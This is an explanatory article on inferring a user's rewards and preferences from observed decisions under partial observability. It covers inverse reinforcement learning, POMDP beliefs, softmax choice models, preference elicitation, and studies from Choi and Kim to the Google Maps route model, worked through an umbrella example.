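# Learning a user's preferences by observing their decisions under partial observability

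## The basic model of a user with beliefs and rewards

Learning preferences from observed decisions means inferring what a person (the user) wants, and how strongly, from what they do over time. The party doing the inferring is the observer, or the assistant if it also acts in the user's surroundings. The observer learns only from the user's behaviour, whereas elicitation by questions relies on what users say they want.

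In machine learning, this task is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a numerical description of what is good, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead infers the reward function from behaviour. In IRL papers, the user is usually called the "expert" or the "agent", and the observer the "learner". Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application of IRL they know of is a Google Maps model of travellers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips.

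*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 1998 statement of the problem. The observer gets a record of the agent's behaviour in varied circumstances, a record of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the environment, and must find the reward function that the agent is optimizing. An assistant usually won't have a full record of the user's sensory inputs. It can see whether someone leaving the house took an umbrella, but usually not which forecast they read or whether they believed it.

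### Preference, utility and reward

A user has a preference when they would rather have one outcome than another. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that, when outcomes are uncertain, the user prefers the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For a sequence of decisions, a reward function assigns a value to each action in each state of the world, and the user tries to maximize the total over time. Rawat and Rust use "reward" and "utility" interchangeably. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), a study of how people infer each other's mental states, also represents a person's desires as a utility function.

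Choi and Kim give transfer as the reason to learn a user's reward function instead of copying the user's habits. Habits fit the situation that produced them, but an assistant that has the reward function can work out what the user would want in a new situation.

We will use an invented example from here on. Each morning a user either carries an umbrella, losing $k = 1$ to the inconvenience, or goes without and loses $L$ if it rains. The user believes that rain has probability $p$. Carrying the umbrella loses the user $k$ whatever the weather, and going without loses $pL$ on average, so an optimal user carries it exactly when $pL > k$. If $p = 0.3$, the user carries it when $L$ is above about 3.33. Because $k = 1$, $L = 5$ means that one soaking is as bad as five mornings of carrying the umbrella. The observer sees the choice and wants to learn $L$.

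### States, signals and beliefs

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). The decision maker always knows the current state, but not what an action will lead to. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has the same structure, except that the decision maker receives only imperfect signals of the state. An MDP consists of $S$, $A$, $T$, $R$ and $\gamma$ in the table below, and a POMDP adds $Z$, $O$ and $b_0$.

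| Component | Meaning | In the umbrella example |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states of the world | Rain today, or dry |
| $A$ | The actions open to the user | Carry, or go without |
| $T(s,a,s')$ | The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ | The chance of rain today given yesterday's weather; the umbrella makes no difference |
| $R(s,a)$ | The immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$ | $-k$ for carrying in any weather, $-L$ for going without in rain, 0 for going without on a dry day |
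| $\gamma$ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | No effect, because today's choice changes nothing about tomorrow |
| $Z$ | The signals the user can receive | A forecast of rain, or of dry weather |
| $O(s',a,z)$ | The probability of signal $z$ once action $a$ has led to state $s'$ | How often the forecast is right |
| $b_0$ | The user's probabilities for the states at the start | The chance of rain on the first morning, before any forecast |

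Most decisions have consequences that outlast the day, and for those the immediate reward is a poor guide. The quantity that matters is the action's long-run value,

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of carrying on from $s'$ in the best way available. In the umbrella example the future is the same whatever the user does, and comparing immediate rewards is enough.

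A user who cannot see the state holds a belief $b$, a probability for each state, and revises it after every action and signal. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, derive the revision from Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,z)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(z \mid b,a)}.$$

The sum is the probability of $s'$ before the signal arrived, given the old belief and the action. Multiplying by $O$ shifts weight toward the states that make the signal likely, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the umbrella user predicts rain with probability 0.3 and then reads a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather. After a forecast of rain, the belief becomes $0.8 \times 0.3$ divided by $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7$, or about 0.63. After a forecast of dry weather, it falls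 to about 0.10. A user with $L = 5$ carries the umbrella after a forecast of rain but not after a forecast of dry weather.

Actions can also change beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four cells with the goal in the third. The other three look alike, and the robot starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of them. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If it does not then see the goal, its belief is 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. If it tries again and still does not see the goal, its belief for the fourth cell rises to 0.74. The robot needs to keep only its current belief because, given that belief, earlier moves and signals add no information about where it is.

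### Policies and imperfect choice

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP, it maps states to actions, $\pi(s) = a$. In a POMDP, it maps histories of actions and signals to actions, and with two actions and two signals there are over a million possible histories after ten steps. Because the belief summarizes the history, the policy can map beliefs to actions instead, $\pi(b) = a$. In the umbrella example, the policy is to carry the umbrella whenever $b(\text{rain}) \times L > k$.

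Some policies can also be represented as a finite-state controller, a graph whose nodes give actions and whose edges determine which node follows each signal. Choi and Kim write such a policy as a pair of functions, $\pi = \langle \psi, \eta \rangle$. At node $n$, the user takes action $\psi(n)$, receives signal $z$, and moves to node $\eta(n,z)$. Two nodes are enough for the umbrella user, one for carrying the umbrella and one for going without it, and each morning's forecast determines which node comes next.

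The tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues is a richer case. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, hearing the tiger once on the left raises the probability that it is there to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would then give $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$ on average, which is worse than the −1 for listening again. If the user hears the tiger on the left a second time, the probability rises to 0.97 and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7. Over the long run, the optimal controller only keeps count of what it hears on each side, listening until one side leads by two and then opening the other door. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the required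 lead rises to five and the controller's graph becomes larger. A user can follow such a graph without calculating probabilities, so a controller can also describe a user who acts by routine.

Real users are not perfectly consistent, and a model that rules out mistakes breaks down at the first one. The usual remedy is softmax choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid b) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(b,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(b,a')}}.$$

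Here $Q(b,a)$ is the long-run value of the action averaged over the user's belief, and $\beta$ measures consistency. At $\beta = 0$ the user picks at random; as $\beta$ grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability. For the umbrella the formula reduces to

$$P(\text{carry}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(pL - k)}}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $L = 5$, carrying is better by half a unit. The user then carries on 62% of mornings if $\beta$ is 1 and on 92% if $\beta$ is 5. The user makes more "mistakes" when the options are nearly tied than when one is much better. This seems roughly right for people, although the exact exponential shape is used for convenience.

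Researchers disagree about where the randomness comes from. For Baker and colleagues, it arises because the user sometimes takes an action that is not the best. Rawat and Rust describe the economists' reading, in which the user always chooses optimally but responds to things the observer cannot see, such as a heavy bag on a particular morning. If these hidden influences add to the rewards and have a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel (or type 1 extreme value) distribution, the softmax formula follows exactly, with $\beta$ equal to one over their scale. On this reading, $\beta$ reflects how much the observer is missing, not how competent the user is.

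### What the user sees and what the observer sees

Partial observability can affect either party. The user may not see the full state of the world, and the observer may not see all of the user's signals, beliefs or actions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of how machines learn from demonstrations, discusses the two cases separately and notes that IRL usually assumes a user who sees everything.

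Baker and colleagues describe a case in which the user sees less than the observer. A student leaves the office for lunch and sees a Korean food truck parked nearby, but a building hides a second parking spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, finds a Lebanese truck in the second spot, and turns back to the Korean one. People watching from above saw both trucks and every step. They judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected a Mexican truck behind the building, although no such truck appears in the scene. These observers could not see the student's initial belief. In Choi and Kim's setting, the observer knows the initial belief and receives the user's signals along with the actions, and can therefore recompute the user's belief at every step, even though the user is still uncertain about the world.

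The observer can also be the one with the limited view. In *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, Suresh and Doshi (2021) have a robot learn to sort onions by watching a human worker. They model the worker as knowing the full state, including which onions are blemished. Other workers block the robot's camera, and the robot cannot always tell a blemished onion from an unblemished one. Shahryari and Doshi (2017) study a similar case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, where the observer wants to slip past a patrolling robot, sees only part of its route, and follows the rest by the sound of its movement.

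An assistant in someone's home will often face both at once, and so does the observer in the umbrella example if the forecasts are hidden. The user with $L = 5$, if perfectly consistent and reading the 80%-accurate forecast each morning, carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain, which is on 38% of mornings. Suppose the observer never sees a forecast and assumes that the user believes in a 30% chance of rain every day. Because the user carries the umbrella on fewer than half the mornings, the observer infers that carrying is the worse option at $p = 0.3$ and concludes that $L$ is below 3.33. Observing more mornings will not correct this, because the error comes from the assumed belief. The economists' reading of softmax does not correct it either, since a hidden forecast does not act like a Gumbel-distributed addition to the rewards.

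### The problem to solve

Given a history of observed behaviour, the observer's task is to find a probability distribution over reward functions that is good enough to act on. Let $x$ stand for the complete history of states, signals, beliefs and actions, and $y$ for the part that reaches the observer, noise included. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R \mid y) \;\propto\; P(R) \sum_{x} P(y \mid x)\,P(x \mid R).$$

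$P(R)$ is the observer's prior belief about the user's rewards. $P(x \mid R)$ comes from the model of the user, which specifies how the world changes, how the user's beliefs change, and how consistently the user chooses. $P(y \mid x)$ describes what the observer is likely to see of a given history. The sum over every complete history that could have produced the observations causes most of the computational difficulty. Suresh and Doshi's method for the sorting line also sums over histories hidden from the observer, but it assumes the user sees everything and keeps only the most probable reward function.

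If nothing is hidden from the observer, the sum shrinks to one term. For a user who also sees the full state, the result is the model of Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where each observed action multiplies the probability of a reward function by a softmax factor. They ask for a distribution because behaviour seldom picks out a single answer. In their four-state illustration, three quite different reward functions all explain the same policy. The umbrella shows this on a smaller scale. Suppose the observer knows the user's beliefs and sees a perfectly consistent user carry at $p = 0.3$ and go without at $p = 0.1$. Then $L$ lies somewhere between 3.33 and 10, and those two mornings cannot narrow it further. (If $p$ is unknown as well, a morning of carrying shows only that $pL$ exceeds 1, which fits a gloomy view of the weather as well as a strong dislike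 of getting wet.)

How precisely the assistant needs to know $L$ depends on the decision. If the chance of rain is 50%, packing the umbrella is right for any $L$ above 2, which includes the whole range from 3.33 to 10. At 20% the dividing line is $L = 5$, inside the range, so the assistant has to weigh the possible values. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one optimal for the average reward function. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average $L$ is 6.67, the expected loss from going without the umbrella is 1.33, and the assistant should pack it. A prior that favoured low values could pull the average below 5, and then the assistant should leave the umbrella behind. The theorem also takes the distribution as fixed, so it doesn't account for the value of watching for another week before deciding.

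## Preference elicitation by watching instead of asking

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone prefers, and by how much, well enough to decide on their behalf. The usual method is to ask. An analyst might offer the umbrella user a choice between carrying the umbrella for certain and going without it, with a 70% chance of staying dry and a 30% chance of getting soaked. Decision theorists call this a standard gamble. If the user is consistent, the analyst can infer from the answer whether $L$ is above or below 3.33.

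On a morning with a 30% chance of rain, the user faces the same gamble without anyone asking. An observer who sees them pick up the umbrella learns their answer, but can't choose the odds, which depend on the weather.

### Choosing the next question

In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) works out what a system should ask a user before making one decision for them. The system knows how likely each decision is to lead to each outcome, but it doesn't know the user's utilities for those outcomes, which range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The hidden state is the user's utility function, and the system has a belief about it, whereas in the umbrella POMDP the weather is hidden from the user. The utility function doesn't change during the interview. The system can either ask a question, which incurs a penalty, or make the decision, which ends the process.

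Each question is a standard gamble about some outcome $i$: would the user rather have $i$ for certain, or the best outcome with probability $l$ and the worst otherwise? A user who makes no errors says yes when the utility of $i$ is at least $l$. Boutilier allows for wrong answers, and the system revises its belief $P$ by Bayes' rule. The value of holding a belief is then

$$V(P) = \max\Big\{\max_d EU(d,P),\;\; \max_q\Big[-c(q) + \gamma \sum_r \Pr(r \mid q, P)\,V(P_r)\Big]\Big\}.$$

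$EU(d,P)$ is the expected utility of making decision $d$ now, $c(q)$ is the cost of question $q$, and $P_r$ is the belief after answer $r$. Because $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, the value of a question includes the value of the questions that might follow it.

That matters because earlier methods looked only one question ahead. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, keep asking until the expected loss from the resulting recommendation falls below a threshold, and they choose each question for its immediate benefit. Boutilier gives an example where this fails. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 and the other four at about 0.05, and each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the user prefers. Six decisions each give an even chance of two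 neighbouring outcomes. A seventh guarantees a separate outcome worth about 0.75.

Before any questions, each of the six gambles is worth about 0.35. If the user says they love outcome 2, two pairs remain possible and the best gamble is worth 0.725, still less than the safe option's 0.75. If they say they don't, the best gamble is worth only 0.5. No single answer can change the decision, so a system that looks only one question ahead asks nothing and takes the safe option. Two or three answers can identify the pair and raise the best gamble's value to 0.95, and each question in Boutilier's experiment reduces utility by only 0.02.

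Planning ahead is hard to compute, though, because the possible utility functions form a continuous space. Boutilier had to approximate the value of each question, and reports that this often caused the program to get stuck in loops or ask nonsensical questions.

### From observed choices to constraints

Boutilier notes in a footnote that any interaction with a user can carry information about their utilities. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) had already developed a method that uses choices alone, in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*. Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005) explain how it works in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*. If the user is rational, the action they chose must have a higher expected utility than the alternatives. Expected utility is a weighted sum of the unknown utilities, so each observed choice gives a linear inequality, and together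 the inequalities define a region of possible utility functions. The method then uses a prior distribution to choose a likely function from that region.

The inequalities are harder to write down when the observer has seen only some of the user's decisions. The value of an early choice depends on what the user would do later, and the observer may never have seen the later decision. Chajewska and her coauthors handle this by bounding the expected utility above and below. This keeps the inequalities linear but makes the region larger than necessary.

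The method also has trouble with inconsistent users. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% on two mornings, and the umbrella user carries the umbrella on one but leaves it at home on the other. Unless the user is exactly indifferent, no fixed $L$ fits both choices. Hansen and colleagues treat such conflicts as signs of changed preferences or of noise, and have to decide which constraints to drop.

### The Bayesian formulation

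In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) use probabilities instead of hard limits. Their observer knows how the environment works and sees a sequence of states $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$. The observer doesn't see the rewards or the user's policy, which may not be the best one for those rewards.

The prior therefore has two layers. $\xi(R)$ gives the plausibility of each reward function before any data, and $\psi(\pi \mid R)$ gives the probability that a user with reward function $R$ follows policy $\pi$. Their product is a joint prior over preferences and behaviour:

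$$\phi(\pi, R) = \psi(\pi \mid R)\,\xi(R).$$

Given a policy, the probability of the whole record is

$$P(s_{1:n}, a_{1:n} \mid \pi) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;T(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t),$$

where the first $T$ factor stands for the probability of the starting state. Bayes' rule would put this expression in the numerator and, averaged over all reward functions, in the denominator. But the $T$ factors don't depend on $R$ or on $\pi$. They come out of both integrals and cancel, leaving the result that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call Lemma 1:

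$$P(R \mid s_{1:n}, a_{1:n}) = \frac{\xi(R)\int \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,d\psi(\pi \mid R)}{\int \xi(R')\int \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,d\psi(\pi \mid R')\,dR'}.$$

The observer learns from the user's choices, not from their outcomes. If the user leaves the umbrella at home and it rains, the rain is not evidence about $L$. The transition probabilities still matter indirectly, because the user's choices depend on where actions are likely to lead.

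The lemma assumes that the user's action depends only on the current state, and that both user and observer see that state. If some states were hidden from the observer, each possible history would have its own transition probabilities, and they would no longer cancel. (Users who act on beliefs about a hidden state need a different model of choice, which is the subject of the next section.)

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis specify $\psi$ by assuming softmax choice, so $R$ and the consistency parameter $\beta$ together determine the policy. The observer doesn't know $\beta$ either, and gives it a gamma prior, a standard distribution over positive numbers. Other assumptions would fit the same framework, such as a prior over how far the user's policy falls short of the best one.

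### One morning's evidence

Suppose the observer of the umbrella user knows that $p = 0.3$ and $\beta = 2$, and thinks $L = 2$ and $L = 5$ equally likely. The softmax formula gives

$$P(\text{carry} \mid L=5) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73, \qquad P(\text{carry} \mid L=2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.8}} \approx 0.31.$$

After one morning with the umbrella, the probability of $L = 5$ is $0.73/(0.73+0.31)$, or about 0.70. Each further morning with it multiplies the odds of $L = 5$ by 2.36, so after three the probability is about 0.93. A morning without the umbrella lowers the probability. After one morning with it and one without, the probability is 0.48, close to the initial 0.5. This method therefore still works for the inconsistent user, whose choices left the system of inequalities without a solution.

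The denominator of the softmax formula is essential because it compares the chosen action with the alternatives. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis criticize the earlier Bayesian model of Ramachandran and Amir for weighting reward functions by $e^{\beta Q}$ alone, which they call an ad hoc choice. In the umbrella example, carrying the umbrella costs 1 whatever $L$ is, so for a single morning $e^{\beta Q}$ is the same for $L = 2$ and $L = 5$. Without the denominator, the observer would learn nothing about which value is right from seeing the user carry the umbrella.

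### Sampling reward functions

With two candidate values of $L$, the observer can do the sums directly. With a reward for every action in every state, the integrals are out of reach, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis draw samples from the posterior with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The procedure is:

1. Draw a candidate reward function from $\xi$ and a candidate $\beta$ from the gamma prior.
2. Solve the MDP for that reward function to get $Q$, and form the softmax policy.
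3. Calculate the probability of the user's observed actions under that policy.
4. Divide by the same probability for the current pair. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the candidate. Otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
5. Record the current pair and start again.

In the umbrella example, after one observation of the user carrying an umbrella, a sampler at $L = 2$ always accepts a proposal of $L = 5$. A sampler at $L = 5$ accepts a proposal of $L = 2$ with probability $0.31/0.73$, or 0.42. Over a long run, the sampler spends 70% of its time at $L = 5$, which matches the exact answer.

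The paper's pseudocode differs from step 4 because it also divides each probability by the prior density. This looks like a slip, since the candidates already come from the prior and the extra division would cancel the prior's influence. The paper's general formula for the algorithm also leads to the ratio without it.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also tried a version that estimates the individual rewards the user received. It alternates between drawing a reward function given a guessed sequence of rewards and drawing a new sequence given that function. This gives the observer a distribution over both, but it requires a stronger assumption about how rewards arise.

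### Doing better than the user

The experiments tested both samplers on randomly generated MDPs and mazes, with 100 runs of each. In the MDPs, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the states, with some overlap. In the mazes, an intended move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise sent the user to a random neighbouring square. A simulated user who chose actions by softmax provided the demonstrations.

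For each method, they took the inferred reward function, worked out the best policy for it, and measured how much that policy lost under the user's true rewards. The comparison covered the user's own policy and five methods of inference:

| Method | Loss compared with the user's own policy |
|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings sampler | Consistently lower, even when the user was nearly optimal |
| Version that also estimates the rewards received | Sometimes lower, but less reliably |
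| Game-theoretic method (Syed and Schapire) | About the same, never lower |
| Linear programming (Ng and Russell) | No better on average, often much worse |
| Earlier Bayesian method (Ramachandran and Amir) | No better on average, often much worse |

An observer can learn a user's preferences from their decisions and then serve those preferences better than the user does. In the umbrella example, a user with $L = 5$ and $\beta = 2$ leaves the umbrella at home on 27% of mornings with a 30% chance of rain, and loses half a unit on average each time. An assistant that infers $L = 5$ packs the umbrella on all such mornings, so it avoids the mistakes it would repeat if it copied the user.

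The experiment favoured the samplers because the simulated users made exactly the kind of mistakes that the samplers assume. The conclusion also depends on those choices being mistakes. On the economists' reading of softmax, the user who left the umbrella at home may have had a good reason, such as a heavy bag that morning, and an assistant that always packs the umbrella would override it. The simulation ruled out such reasons by leaving them out of the true reward function.

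### Watching compared with asking

Answering questions about preferences takes effort. Boutilier notes that people find it very hard to put numbers on their own utilities, and his model applies a penalty to every question. Being watched while going about their day takes no extra effort from users, unless they have to stage a demonstration for the observer.

A question usually gives more information for its length than an observation, mainly because the system can choose what to ask. If there is only a 5% chance of rain, users with $L = 2$ and $L = 5$ both mostly leave the umbrella at home, so seeing a user do this lowers the probability of $L = 5$ only from 0.50 to 0.49. An observer could learn very little from a dry month, during which an analyst could still ask what the user would do if the chance of rain were 30%. With the 3% error rate in Boutilier's experiments, a single answer in favour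 of the umbrella would raise the probability of $L = 5$ to 0.97, more than three observed mornings did. That rate is an assumption, however, and people's answers about hypothetical rain may be less reliable.

Honesty is harder to judge. Boutilier mentions users who might conceal their preferences from a system that pursues its own profit, for instance in bargaining. Behaviour is harder to fake than an answer, because a user can easily claim to hate getting wet, but pretending to by carrying an umbrella means putting up with the inconvenience $k$ every morning. A user who knows about the observer may still think this worthwhile, and a later section deals with how observation changes behaviour. Honest behaviour can also mislead. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) cites research by Basu and colleagues in which people wanted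 a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they did. An observer that learned only from their driving would have got this wrong, and asking them could have corrected it.

### Watching first, then asking

Bıyık and colleagues combine demonstrations with questions in DemPref, a method for teaching robots. They model the user's reward function as a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot arm's distance from its goal and its height above the table, so the robot only has to learn the weights $w$. The user first demonstrates the task. The robot assumes that the probability of a demonstration increases exponentially with its reward, which gives it a rough belief about $w$. It then shows the user pairs of movements and asks which is better.

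A comparison between two options gives at most one bit of information, so the robot needs to choose its pairs well. An obvious rule is to pick a pair for which it can't predict the answer. Bıyık and colleagues show how badly this can go: under an earlier method based on that idea, showing the user two identical movements counts as an ideal question. Their own rule picks the question $q$ that maximizes

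$$I(w; r \mid q) = H(r \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(r \mid w, q)\big],$$

where $r$ is the user's answer and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the robot doesn't know what the user will say. The second is small when the user does. A car that asks whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour may split its range of guesses neatly in half, but the passenger can't tell the speeds apart, and the question scores badly.

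The robot stops asking when the burden of the best remaining question outweighs the value of the information. Unlike Boutilier's system, it values information about $w$ whether or not the answer could change what it does. This keeps it from stopping too early in cases like the ring of outcomes, but it can also take up the user's time with details that make no practical difference.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come first, because the robot can then use them to choose better questions. This follows directly for a single question. Their theorem extends the claim to a series of questions, but the proof seems incomplete because the robot picks questions one at a time, and the best next question may not be the first question in the best series. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, starting with the demonstration gave slightly but consistently better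 results on all four tasks.

In a driving simulation, one demonstration also let the robot learn as much from 10 comparisons as it otherwise learned from 30. More demonstrations didn't always help. With a robot arm that was hard to control, three demonstrations gave worse results than one because poor demonstrations made the robot confident in the wrong weights.

In a study with a physical robot arm, 15 people taught it to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each person used DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and Bayesian IRL, with five demonstrations. They rated the robot better at the task after DemPref and said they would rather use DemPref again. After Bayesian IRL, the robot often didn't move toward the goal, because it had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the obstacle. They did not find DemPref easier to use, and some complained about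 waiting around 45 seconds for each question.

The result applies less to watching people in ordinary life. The participants were steering an unfamiliar robot arm from a keyboard, and many struggled with it. People have more practice at everyday decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella.

### Route preferences from Google Maps

Drivers are also practised at choosing routes, and there are many of them. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned route preferences from trips that people made with the app's navigation switched on. Rawat and Rust single out this study for its size. It has about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and each action is a turn onto the next stretch. The reward for a stretch depends on its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and similar features. The largest model also learns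 a separate adjustment for each stretch from the trips.

Learning rewards works better here than learning policies, because a single reward function covers every destination, while a system that learned policies would need a separate one for each. An ordinary route-finding algorithm can then use the reward function to plan the route.

Barnes and colleagues had to decide how far ahead the driver in their model looks when making a softmax choice. In their best version, the driver weighs all routes over the next ten stretches of road and assumes the single best route after that. This version gave slightly better routes than one in which the driver weighs every route to the destination, and it trained 70% faster. They suggest that people may plan similarly, carefully for the near part of a journey and approximately beyond it.

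They then tested how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the driver took:

| Method | Driving, worldwide | Mopeds and scooters, nine metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest predicted route | 38.9% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| Learned reward function | 49.6% | 55.6% |

Barnes and colleagues report a relative improvement over the hand-tuned version of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. The choice of IRL algorithm made little difference. In the nine test areas, the best version matched 50.3% of driving routes, and a version of Bayesian IRL with the same reward model matched 49.9%. The reward model mattered more. With a simple weighted sum of features, the best algorithm matched 45.5%.

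The Google Maps study tested how well its routes matched what drivers did, whereas Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis knew their simulated users' true rewards and could show that the inferred policy served them better. Nobody knows the true rewards of Google Maps users, so the study can't show whether a recommended route that differs from the driver's is a mistake or an improvement. The drivers were also using an app that suggests routes, which may have influenced the choices the model learned from. The reward functions describe regions rather than individual drivers, and Barnes and colleagues leave personal preferences to future work.

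They also warn that some of the learned rewards won't reflect what users want. In Nottingham, for example, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, though the gate is never closed. Drivers went through it anyway, and the model accounted for this by giving that stretch of road a large positive reward. The recommended route was right, but the drivers chose it because they knew the gate was open, not because they had any special liking for it.

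## Which rewards explain a user who acts on incomplete information

An observer that knows what the user knows can avoid mistakes like the one about the gate in Nottingham. Choi and Kim work out how to infer rewards in that case. Their observer knows the whole POMDP except the reward function, and looks for one that makes the user's behaviour optimal.

In the umbrella example, the observer who never saw the forecasts wrongly put $L$ below 3.33. An observer who sees them can use the user's updated beliefs, which are a 0.63 chance of rain after a forecast of rain and a 0.10 chance after a forecast of dry weather. Because the user carries the umbrella only after a forecast of rain, $0.63L \geq 1$ and $0.10L \leq 1$. With unrounded probabilities, $L$ lies between 1.58 and 10.33. This range is wide, but it contains the true value, 5.

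### Why beliefs make the problem harder

When the user sees the full state, the observer can use a test by Ng and Russell, which Choi and Kim extend. It compares the user's action in each state with every other action, on the assumption that the user returns to the usual policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) \geq Q^{\pi}(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

If no single change helps in any state, no other policy is better. If the user could see the tiger, the tiger problem would have two states and three actions, so four inequalities would be enough.

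In the tiger problem, the user acts on a belief, the probability that the tiger is on the left, which can be any number from 0 to 1. A finite MDP has a finite number of policies that map states to actions, but even this small POMDP has infinitely many policies, because a policy can be represented by a controller with any number of nodes. The observer would also have to compare the policies at every belief, since one policy may be better than another when both sides are equally likely but worse when the user is nearly certain where the tiger is.

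Choi and Kim first assume that the observer already has the user's policy as a finite-state controller. This can happen in practice. Engineers may have written the rules of a spoken dialogue system by hand without ever stating the reward function behind them. (Learning a controller from behaviour is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

### Turning optimality into inequalities

The value of being at node $n$ when the world is in state $s$ satisfies

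$$V(n,s) = R(s,\psi(n)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\psi(n),s') \sum_{z} O(s',\psi(n),z)\,V(\eta(n,z),s').$$

At each node, the user takes the node's action, receives the reward, and moves to the node that the next signal selects. Writing this as an equation for $V(n,s)$ for each pair of node $n$ and state $s$ gives a linear system. Solving it expresses each $V(n,s)$ as a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The weight on $R(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the user takes action $a$ in state $s$, which the observer can calculate without knowing any reward. Averaging over the user's belief $b$ gives $V(n,b) = \sum_s b(s)V(n,s)$, which is also linear in the rewards.

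For example, the umbrella user who follows the forecast carries the umbrella on 38% of mornings and gets soaked on 6%, so the policy's average reward per morning is $-0.38k - 0.06L$ for any $k$ and $L$. The statement that one policy is at least as good as another is then a linear inequality in the rewards, and standard software handles large numbers of these inequalities well. The remaining difficulty is choosing a finite set of alternatives and beliefs to compare.

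### Three ways to choose the comparisons

Choi and Kim use only beliefs that the user can reach by following the controller. They offer three methods for the alternative policies and illustrate these methods with a controller that has two nodes, two actions and two signals.

In a **one-step deviation**, the user takes any action at one node, moves to any node after each signal, and then follows the original controller. The example has two actions, two nodes and two signals, so the method generates $2 \times 2^2 = 8$ deviations for each node, or 16 in total. In general, it generates $|N||A||N|^{|Z|}$ deviations, where $|N|$, $|A|$ and $|Z|$ are the numbers of nodes, actions and signals.

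The dynamic-programming update generates every possible new node whose successors belong to the existing controller. There are 8 such nodes in the example. The method relies on Hansen's theorem that adding the useful new nodes to a controller that isn't optimal produces one that is at least as good at every belief and better at some. If the controller is optimal, no new node beats it at any belief.

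Using the witness theorem, the observer creates new nodes by taking an existing node and redirecting one signal at a time. With two nodes, two signals and one alternative destination per signal, this gives 4 new nodes. A node's value contains a separate term for each signal, so if no single redirection helps at a given belief, no combination of them can help either, as long as the action stays the same. For actions that the user never takes, the method must still generate every combination. If the user takes every action at some node, the number of new nodes is at most $|N|^2|Z|$, which does not grow exponentially with the number of signals.

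The first two methods produce the same inequalities despite their different counts, because in Choi and Kim's formulas the value of a deviation depends on the new action, the new successors and the belief, but not on the node it replaces. The second method avoids recalculating the same values for each node.

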